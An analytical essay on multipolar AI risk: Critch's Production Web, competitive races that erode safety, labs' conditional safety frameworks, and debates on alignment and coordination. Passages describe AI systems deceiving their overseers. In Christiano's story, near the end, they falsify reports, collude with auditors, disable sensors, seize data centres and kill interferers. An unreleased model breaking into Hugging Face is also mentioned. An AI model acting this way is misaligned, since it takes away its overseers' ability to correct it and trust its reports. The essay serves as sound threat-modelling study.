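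Alexander was less sure than Critch that this could happen. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should end up serving people, at least indirectly. The exception would be a closed loop, such as a steel company that sells only to a maker of mining robots and takes its payment in robots. Alexander saw no reason why anyone would pay to create such a loop, so it would have to form by accident. He also worried that small errors would add up. If each company served its customer's purpose 99 per cent faithfully, only about 37 per cent of the original purpose would survive a chain of a hundred companies.

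The Production Web gives one answer to his doubt. Nobody sets out to create a closed loop of automated companies, but one forms because these companies prefer to trade with partners as fast as themselves, which are other automated companies. Critch adds to the idea of an ascended economy the claim that the route there doesn't depend on who takes which step.

Critch says that several of his peers were reminded of another essay by Alexander, *Meditations on Moloch*, in which he asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. Alexander's answer is Moloch, an ancient demon, by which he means that no one in particular does. In one of his examples, rats on a crowded island give up art because rats that spend all their time looking for food outlive the artists. This closely resembles the competition in the Production Web. However, "Moloch" stands for outcomes that the participants dislike, while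 an agent-agnostic process can be one they welcome, as it is for the people walking to the restaurant for dinner.

*Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about societies that are stuck. For example, buyers and sellers may all prefer a new website for classified advertisements, but each group waits for the other to move first. Critch interprets being stuck as being robust to attempts to get unstuck, so he counts such cases as robust agent-agnostic processes. The emphasis differs because Yudkowsky's traders stay where they are, while the companies in the Production Web keep changing in a direction that nobody can alter alone.

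Structural risk is the concept closest to robust agent-agnostic processes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting dangers into accidents and misuse, because both labels direct attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than which skier set it off. They cite an interpretation of the First World War in which railway timetables pushed governments towards war, because the schedules interlocked so closely that countries had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them. In many such situations, they argue, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk basically unchanged.

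*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats the avalanche point in a footnote as essentially the same idea as Critch's. But the avalanche comparison covers only half of Critch's idea. Any skier can trigger the avalanche, so the danger is agent-agnostic, but nothing in the comparison would restore the danger if somebody made the slope safe. Critch himself complains that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to the control loops that keep bad structures in place. One thorough repair may be enough where there is no such loop, but a loop can undo the repair.

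Whittlestone and her co-author also see structure as a way of looking at risks, so they think it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The same event can involve bad incentives, incompetence and malice. Critch agrees that categories overlap, and says a war that starts with a faulty sensor is both an accident and the result of a harmful process. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, has since applied the structural view to the rapid spread of AI through industry.

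### How to test the claim

It is easy to make a claim of this kind that nothing could refute. Critch says that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind the automated companies, only that they fall behind eventually. If they are still keeping up after twenty years, a defender can always say that "eventually" hasn't arrived. A usable test has three steps:

1. Name the loop. Say what counts as a disturbance, what corrects it, and how long the correction takes.
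2. Swap the actors. Say which ones leave, who replaces them, and what remains the same.
3. Predict the result, with a date, before looking.

If the disturbance lasts much longer than predicted, the loop is missing or weak. If the new actors produce a lasting change in the result, the process depended on the old ones.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a real case, the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that sudden stops would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. The proposed loop is that teams whose cars look clumsy lose their funding. If that is right, other engineers under the same pressure would also have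 disabled the brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't compare Uber with other companies, so their account is plausible but untested. If most rivals under similar pressure had left their brakes on, the decisions of Uber's own managers and engineers would be the better explanation.

The hardest swap is to replace actors with others who want something different. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander's pessimism depends on completely selfish actors, and that making them 95 per cent selfish would be enough to change the outlook. The two companies that were deciding whether to test their AI systems show when this works. Skipping the tests gained a company 1 and cost its rival 3. Suppose that every company counts a rival's loss at a twentieth of its own. With *n* companies, skipping is then worth

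1 − 0.05 × 3 × (*n* − 1)

With two companies this is 0.85, so both still skip testing, but with eight it is −0.05, so all of them test. A little concern for others has more effect in a larger group because each company's carelessness hurts more companies.

But considerate companies still earn 4 less than a company that skips tests, because they pay for tests and suffer as much as it does from the damage it causes. If investors move their money to whoever earns most, considerate companies shrink, and after some years the selfish ones dominate again. An experiment that replaces selfish companies with considerate ones therefore has to run long enough for investors to respond. If it stopped after one round, considerate motives would appear to solve the problem, even if the considerate companies would have disappeared within ten more rounds.

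The lead in the race among AI companies has already passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, and progress did not slow. This suggests that any company capable of leading can take over the role, but it is a weak test because both companies stayed in the race. The loss of a leading laboratory would be a better test. If the top three were within a few months of one another, an agent-agnostic race should make up for the loss in months. If the frontier instead stalled for years, that would mean progress had depended more on that laboratory than on the race.

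## How rivalry lowers safety standards

Progress did not slow when the lead in AI passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, but rivals can maintain their pace by taking less care. In a race to the bottom, rivals lower a standard step by step because whoever keeps it falls behind. OpenAI states in its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that it is concerned about late development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

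The two companies in the earlier payoff table could only test or skip the tests, and neither was ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a matter of degree and lets some teams be more capable than others. Its model shows how much safety a leader can keep without losing the race when a rival is close behind.

### How a lead limits safety

Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

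Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. The follower's two options are worth

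overtake: *s* − *d*

let the leader win: *s*(1 − *e*)

The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − *d* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, *d*/*e*)

This matches the result in the paper. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With *e* = 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

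To see how the teams get there, suppose both start at full safety with *e* = 1. The follower cuts its safety to just under 0.8, which would be enough to win, and the leader responds by going slightly below 1. The two keep undercutting each other. Because the follower places no value on the leader's success, it stops only when its own safety reaches 0 and the leader's is down to 0.2. With *e* = 0.5, the follower stops when the leader reaches 0.4. Overtaking would then require cutting its own safety to 0.2, and winning at that level is worth 0.2 to the follower, the same as letting the leader win.

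In both cases the follower loses the race, but the leader becomes careless because the follower is close enough to win. A race to the bottom can therefore happen even if the follower never overtakes the leader.

### More teams and more information

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Full safety costs one unit of capability, so a large *μ* means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. If *n* teams land at random on a line of length *μ*, they divide it into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. The gap between the best two teams is one of these pieces, so the average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as teams join. Provided that *μ* is no larger than *e*,

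chance of disaster = 1 − *μ* ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1))

When *μ* and *e* are both 1, this gives 67 per cent for two teams, 83 per cent for five and 91 per cent for ten.

All the teams would be better off if they could agree on full safety before learning who was strongest. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff from the race. For two teams with *μ* = *e* = 1, the expected payoff is 1/6 each, compared with 1/2 each if both took full precautions. This is the same collective action problem as in the payoff table, except that there is now a leader and a follower.

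Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
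| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams do not know where they stand. Such a team cannot tell whether cutting a precaution would change the result, but it knows that the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. When two well-matched teams can each see where the other stands, both know that the smallest cut could decide the race, so both cut almost all their precautions.

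The two lower rows show that knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. A weak team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities cuts corners on safety even if they are all weaker. If it knew their capabilities and enmity was low, a modest lead would let it be careful. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and *μ* is large, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

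### Changing the rules of the race

Some of the model's assumptions exaggerate the danger. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, although real customers will pay for a reliable product. Each team chooses its level of precaution only once, so it can't reward a rival for restraint or punish it for carelessness. The teams also compete for a single prize, while real AI companies sell one model after another. Other assumptions understate the danger. Every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and the losers' AI never causes a disaster later. Real teams may underestimate the risk, and a careless company in third place can still release something dangerous.

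*To regulate or not* (2019) replaced the single choice with a series of development steps. Teams that follow safety procedures use extra resources at each step and advance more slowly than teams that ignore them. In the model, only the team that takes a risk is exposed to it, an assumption that fits a product that might ruin its maker but not an AI that might harm everyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is mainly about timing. A player that has worked on safety for time *τ* can launch its AI safely with probability 1 − exp(−*λτ*), where *λ* is the speed at which it learns. If *λ* were 0.5 a year, an invented figure, one year of work would give a 39 per cent chance of a safe launch and three years 78 per cent. Waiting longer makes a launch safer, but a rival may launch first. The model has only two players, and both have the same fixed *λ*, so neither can learn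 faster by spending more on safety research.

Information has a different effect in models where companies interact repeatedly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), every company's research adds to a shared risk of disaster, and companies learn what their rivals have built internally only after a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Fudenberg and Koh's findings from a two-company model of this kind. The companies can go on racing for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, because neither can be sure that the other has slowed down too.

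The two kinds of model therefore have opposite implications for publishing capabilities. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining loss would usually raise the risk. If companies can respond to one another over many rounds, publishing could help them slow down together. The repeated model fits today's companies better, since they release AI systems every few months and watch one another closely. It would fit less well near the end of a race if the winner could stop everyone else, because the others would have no later round in which to retaliate.

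*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates three reasons for hurrying: impatience for the rewards, harm that falls on others, and the wish to beat a rival. A company without rivals would still be impatient and might still disregard harm to outsiders, so rivalry is not the only reason for poor safety, but it does seem to make safety worse. The paper cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more companies shifts more of those resources from safety to speed.

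*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing is in a country's or company's interest. Racing brings risks for the racer, its rewards may be smaller than people expect, and it makes opponents more likely to race too. In the earlier payoff table, a company that skipped its tests saved 4 and suffered 3 in damage. If it suffered 5 instead, it would test whatever its rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly models how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments depend on decision-makers believing that the danger to themselves is large. Armstrong and colleagues' model already includes that danger, since a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, but the teams in it still race when the gap is small.

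Researchers have also asked people to play simplified AI races. In the race described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances by 1 in each round it develops safely and by 1.5 in each round it does not, but every unsafe round makes it more likely to lose everything it has earned, including the prize. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The pressure therefore affects real people as well as the perfectly rational teams in the theory, at least when only points are at stake.

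### What the laboratories promise

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do before training or releasing such a model. These frameworks are a good place to look for a race to the bottom, because companies sometimes state in them what they will do if their rivals are less careful.

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. The October 2024 version qualified this promise with a footnote, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, about the possibility that a rival would cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

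In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and stopped promising to meet its full safety standards regardless of what other developers did. The version in force since July (Anthropic, 2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

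The current policy makes three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which means roughly models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
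- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises applies when a close rival is careless. Anthropic may then argue that its models add little to a risk that others are creating anyway. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision, and Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in any situation and would strongly consider doing so.

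Anthropic's promise about being in the lead closely resembles *s* = min(1, *d*/*e*). The company commits to full precautions while its lead is large, but not once the lead shrinks. It adopted this policy before any rival had undercut it, just as the leader in the model reduces its safety even though the follower never overtakes it.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

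The requirement to stay above the rival sets a minimum standard, but that minimum falls if the rival lowers its own standards. Two companies with this clause could not lower each other's standards, because neither may fall below the other. A third company without the clause could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. The condition about overall risk would prevent this if OpenAI applied it strictly, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

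Google DeepMind has taken a different approach. According to ConductAtlas, it acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. Protecting one model from theft, for example, helps little if thieves can steal an equally good one elsewhere. This acknowledgement doesn't by itself allow a lower standard, though it could serve as a reason to do less. The company made its requirements stricter in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it now begins to assess and reduce some risks before they reach the critical level, and has raised its security standard for models that people could misuse.

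The research organisation GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not keep. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change, which was meant to prepare for careless rivals, as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Models held back

A company can weaken its promises and still behave carefully. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Another of its unreleased models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and began rewriting the framework. OpenAI said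 the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that applied to all of a laboratory's work, a rival that skipped the monitoring could do 1.2 times as much with the same chips. This might matter a great deal between two laboratories a few months apart, but it is small compared with the difference between the largest American data centre and one of China's largest. In the model's terms, *d* is small for the race among American companies, and *μ* is larger for the contest between the two countries.

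OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber activity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This is a higher standard than approval before release, because a model can do damage inside the laboratory during training.

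Other reports, however, suggest that OpenAI has cut back its safety work. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly made its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic also announced a delay on 30 November, postponing training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It said it might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, which suggests that investors do not always punish caution.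 However, one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have seen the delay as a sign that the next model was very powerful.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also produces a race to the bottom, and that a company has more influence on others when it leads but speeds up the whole field by leading. The mechanism is plausible for practices that employees and customers can see and value, but it would be weaker for precautions that nobody outside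 the company notices until they fail.

### Why aviation did not race downward

The best-studied case against the model comes from aviation. For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt interviewed a wide range of aviation experts to find out whether competition had made companies careless with AI. According to the Longterm Wiki, he found little sign that competition was lowering safety standards and some sign that it was gradually raising them. According to Gupta's summary (2020), Hunt favours using AI first where a mistake cannot bring down an aircraft, such as in route planning or predictive maintenance. Companies can develop standards there before they let AI help with flight control.

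Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, yet flying is generally safe, so rivalry alone evidently does not lower safety standards. Aviation differs from Armstrong and colleagues' race in what it takes to win. An aircraft maker that finishes an unsafe design early cannot sell it until regulators certify it, and Gupta notes that trade also depends on other countries accepting that the aircraft is safe. Caution is then part of a competitor's capability, *c*, instead of being subtracted from it. Crashes are also public, and they badly damage the manufacturer's and the airline's business. The 737 MAX crashes show that these protections can fail.

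AI companies have only some of these incentives. A customer can notice an unreliable coding assistant but cannot easily see whether a laboratory monitored its training runs. AI companies also have less time to learn. Aviation spent decades investigating accidents, whereas a leading AI laboratory may be only a few months ahead of its closest rival. Hunt's case shows that institutions can keep speed from leading to carelessness, but it gives little reason to expect AI companies to manage this without such institutions.

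### Whether different companies felt the same pressure

If the race is an agent-agnostic process, companies with different leaders and aims should move in the same direction. Anthropic is the most informative case because it seemed the leading company most likely to keep an unconditional safety promise. By Amodei's account, he helped found it to reduce the risks of AI across the whole industry. Yet Anthropic gave up its promise because, in reasoning very close to that behind OpenAI's clause, a company cannot make the world safe by being careful while its rivals are not.

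The two companies' policies are not independent evidence, however, because the companies read each other's frameworks and hire from the same small group of people. Anthropic's footnote about less careful rivals came six months before OpenAI's clause, so imitation could explain part of the similarity. Google DeepMind fits the pattern less well, because it tightened its requirements less than two months after Anthropic loosened its promises.

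In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's leaders made a similar argument in November when they called for common limits on future systems. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that, in their view, a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and that OpenAI's own pause hurt its competitive position. The employees' statement is the better evidence, because companies have an interest in blaming their rivals for risks they choose to take, while many of the employees would presumably have found it easier to say nothing.

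The companies also do less alone than they want everyone to do. Amodei wants companies that have built a much stronger model to wait about 60 to 90 days before they use it to develop its successor. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. A company may have other reasons to begin with a short trial, but one would expect such a gap if acting alone put a company at a disadvantage.

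The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than a full race to the bottom. Competitive pressure affected Anthropic and OpenAI despite their different aims, most clearly in the promises they will no longer make, but it did not make their conduct steadily worse. In 2026 both held back work and added precautions after their models proved capable of causing real damage. Those pauses lasted only weeks, short enough for a company to keep its place in the race. None of the three companies has yet shown that it would pause for a year while a less careful rival overtook it.

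## Whether competition would override the owners' wishes

Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their safety promises under competitive pressure, but the people who run them made that choice and could still reverse it. In Critch's Production Web story, the owners cannot reverse course, and their automated companies end up destroying the air that the shareholders breathe. Critch published the story on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and commenters argued at length about whether this could happen if every company's AI served its owners faithfully. His main opponents were Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, who both work on alignment, and Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model in which a leader gives up safety because a rival is close behind.

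### Why a company would let its shareholders die

Kosoy thought that the companies' software fails the people who own and use it. If so, the story is about ordinary misalignment, which would be dangerous whether there were one company or many.

Christiano raised the same objection. Competition would also force a company whose AI served its shareholders to automate everything, trade with the other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but it wouldn't determine what the company did with the wealth it built up. He asked at what point the company would use that wealth against its shareholders, and why, if food and oxygen ran short, it would put less effort into securing them than into building factories.

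Put in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. Competition forces every company to automate and reinvest about as fast as its rivals.
2. A company whose AI serves its shareholders can keep up.
3. The shareholders can still decide how to use what the company earns.
4. They want to stay alive, so the AI spends whatever that takes.
5. If they die anyway, the AI was not serving them.

Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. This is a fair warning about what goal to give an automated company, but it doesn't refute Kosoy and Christiano, who would say an AI is misaligned if it poisons its owners to raise the share price.

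Step 4 has a more serious gap. A company can buy food and shelter for its own shareholders, but they share the atmosphere with everyone else. Kosoy acknowledged from the start that AI systems with different users might ruin something they all need. One commenter gave the example of two AI systems that put 90 per cent weight on human values and 10 per cent on controlling resources, and compete until the Earth is uninhabitable.

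A small model suggests that two systems like this would probably hold back, but that many would not. Suppose there are *n* systems. Each gives weight *a* to human welfare and 1 − *a* to its own control of resources. By grabbing resources, a system gains one unit of control and destroys 1/*n* of human welfare. It will grab if

1 − *a* > *a* ÷ *n*, which means *n* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

At *a* = 0.9, a system gains from grabbing only if there are at least ten systems. With ten, all of them grab, human welfare falls to zero, and each system ends up with 0.1 by its own measure instead of the 0.9 it would have had if none had grabbed. The threshold rises to 100 systems at *a* = 0.99 and 10,000 at *a* = 0.9999. The same calculation applies to an AI that serves its owner perfectly if the owner cares a little about getting richer and the damage falls on everybody.

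Step 4 therefore needs either an agreement among the companies or a government that can impose one. Christiano expected well-aligned machines to seek such agreements on their owners' behalf, but Critch expected these attempts to fail unless researchers made progress on how AI systems bargain.

### Why boards might stop checking

Critch's main reply addressed step 2. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets its board regularly so that the members can correct its decisions. The meetings work, but they slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board would like the others to stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it, partly because of competition law. The company drifts away from what its owners want, even though the AI obeys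 throughout.

Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. If, for illustration, each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of the owners' purpose and a meeting with the board restored all of it, the loss at any time would depend on how many decisions had been made since the last meeting.

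| Decisions between meetings | Share of the owners' purpose left |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | practically nothing |

In the table, a board that meets with its AI every thousand decisions stays in control, but one that waits for a hundred thousand loses it. This result depends on the assumption that errors pile up until a human steps in. An AI that really wanted to serve its owners would look for its own mistakes and correct them, so errors would not compound. Critch considered this possibility but doubted that self-correction would work for systems that are only nearly aligned.

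Christiano did not accept that the chief executive was aligned. He argued that if an assistant takes your belongings, refuses to return them and behaves well only when you check every day, the assistant is the problem. In his view, the AI systems in the story know of actions that would be much better for their owners and don't care. He called this a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

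This is partly a dispute about words, since Critch was willing to call such companies "misaligned" if Christiano preferred. Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement was over how much effort the meetings would take. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned and competition stops the board from correcting it. If the correction took a large part of the effort that went into training, the board bought a badly misaligned system.

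The meetings would probably become harder over time. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that AI systems will think quickly, exist in large numbers and have seen far more data about their own fields than any person has. People who deploy an AI system now often have to understand it quite well, but he expects AI to take over that job too. A board could then be unable to judge the answers it received, however many meetings it held.

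Critch and Christiano also disagreed about which problems companies will fix without help. Critch expected large technology companies to work hard on making AI do what they want, so he advised new researchers to study cooperation between AI systems instead. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, that a research field is hard to expand quickly, and that many customers would be content with AI that only appears to do a good job. He also thought Critch's story, in which companies deploy AI that ends up cheating them, was inconsistent with Critch's earlier argument that reliability matters more than almost anything else when companies decide whether to deploy a technology. Critch answered that companies want AI reliable enough to give them an advantage over their rivals, which is a lower bar than AI reliable enough for humanity to survive. Anthropic's promise to take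 full precautions only while it has a large lead fits that answer fairly well.

### Whether the machines could make the deal

If every board wishes the others would slow down, an obvious solution is to let the AI systems negotiate. One commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't warn their boards and then negotiate an agreement among themselves. Kosoy similarly argued that people with well-aligned AI could ask it to design AI that cooperates better, and that even an uncooperative system would have reason to change itself if it thought others might do the same.

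*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues instead that several well-aligned systems could still fail to reach a bargain, with catastrophic results, and that people can't safely leave this problem for the systems to solve. Developers are better placed to solve it in advance, for example by making their systems compatible enough to avoid destructive conflict.

Each side in a bargain needs a reason to believe the other, as well as skill at bargaining. A comment on *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* notes that a sentence proves nothing by itself, unlike an antelope's leap, which shows that the animal is healthy. People believe one another's statements when they live under institutions that reward honesty. An automated company could easily promise to slow down while speeding up, so its rivals would want inspections, or a court that could punish it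 for breaking its promise.

Kosoy's proposal looks strongest if capable AI systems exist for some time before the race becomes desperate. If they have only a few months, they may work out a good agreement that nobody can enforce.

### Whether governments would step in

Shulman thought the focus should be on governments rather than boards, because governments have power over boards. He noted that the world economy produced more than $130 trillion a year, of which the United States produced more than $20 trillion, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

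His figures give these countries about 42 per cent of the world economy, but he seems to have divided national totals at market exchange rates by a world total adjusted for local prices. At market rates the world produced about $85 trillion in 2020, which would put the countries' share near 64 per cent and strengthen his case.

Shulman's argument depends on AI being honest with its own government, at least about an approaching extermination. Such AI would tell the leaders of each great power that unregulated AI was going to kill them along with everyone else. Only a handful of governments would have to agree, and they could give up a good deal of growth and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He compared their motive to the fear of nuclear war, which is more immediate than concern about the climate. He saw an important exception in the possibility that AI might let small companies or countries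 match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* also concludes that the number of actors matters. Its author thinks humanity could survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was, and put the chance at 10 per cent or more that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 per cent. He had lowered both estimates considerably over the previous three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers and governments had begun to press for regulation.

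Shulman agreed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also thought a revolt of AI systems could easily involve software from several companies or countries. But he expected most of the danger in both cases to go away if each system was reasonably well aligned with its owner. One commenter objected that honest military AI might be wrong about how a war would go.

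Five years later, there is some evidence on whether governments will intervene. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened its rules again in November 2026, so a government will evidently override its own companies' commercial interests over AI. But the United States did this to stay ahead of China, and Shulman's argument requires the two countries to slow down together. He argues persuasively that a few governments could stop the Production Web, but gives less reason to think they would agree in time, especially if each suspected the others' warnings were a trick.

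Christiano also took the danger from AI seriously. In a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation. He thought complete failure would make it close to 100 per cent worse. He disagreed with Critch mostly about what would cause a disaster and what to work on first.

### Christiano's own story

In April 2021 Christiano published a story that resembles the Production Web on the surface. In it, AI runs factories, manages investments, designs weapons and builds more AI. People can no longer follow the details, so they judge AI systems by results. They can see that their investments are growing, that customers like the products and that their cities survive in war games.

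Some of these results turn out to be false. An AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it still look cheerful.

People respond sensibly by training the systems to avoid anything that will later look like fraud, adding more cameras, and auditing the auditors. The new checks work for years. But AI systems also design and run these checks, and eventually nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. A country that shut the machinery down alone would lose its military position, so none does. In the end the machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, and replace the incoming data with false data that always looks good. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

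Competition keeps everyone on this path, but Christiano insisted that every machine in the story is misaligned. Each one looks for plans that people will later judge to be good, whether or not the results are actually good. The story has no machine that tries to help people but can't because of how the others behave. He did not offer the story as a forecast. It assumes that alignment is somewhat harder than he expected and that society handles AI more competently, and it still ends worse than he expected.

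Rohin Shah, who wrote a regular newsletter on alignment research, found both stories fairly plausible. He thought each required failures of both alignment and coordination, and would no longer be very plausible if people largely fixed either problem. Critch agreed. Shah thought technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but that it mattered more which subject interested them.

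If both failures are necessary and independent, the risk is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other. For example, if the chances were 40 and 50 per cent, the risk would be 20 per cent, and halving either chance would reduce it to 10. So Critch and Christiano could both be right about the value of their own work. But the failures are probably connected. A rushed company has less time to align its AI, and untrustworthy AI makes an agreement harder to negotiate, so the two failures are likely to occur together. In that case the risk is higher than 20 per cent, but progress on one problem also helps with the other.

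### What owners lose by spending

Competition would override the owners' wishes only if looking after people cost a company so much that it fell behind. Christiano thought this cost was tiny. He gave the example of an investor who saves 95 per cent of their income and spends the rest on living well, while the average investor saves 99 per cent. He said that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the first investor's share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half.

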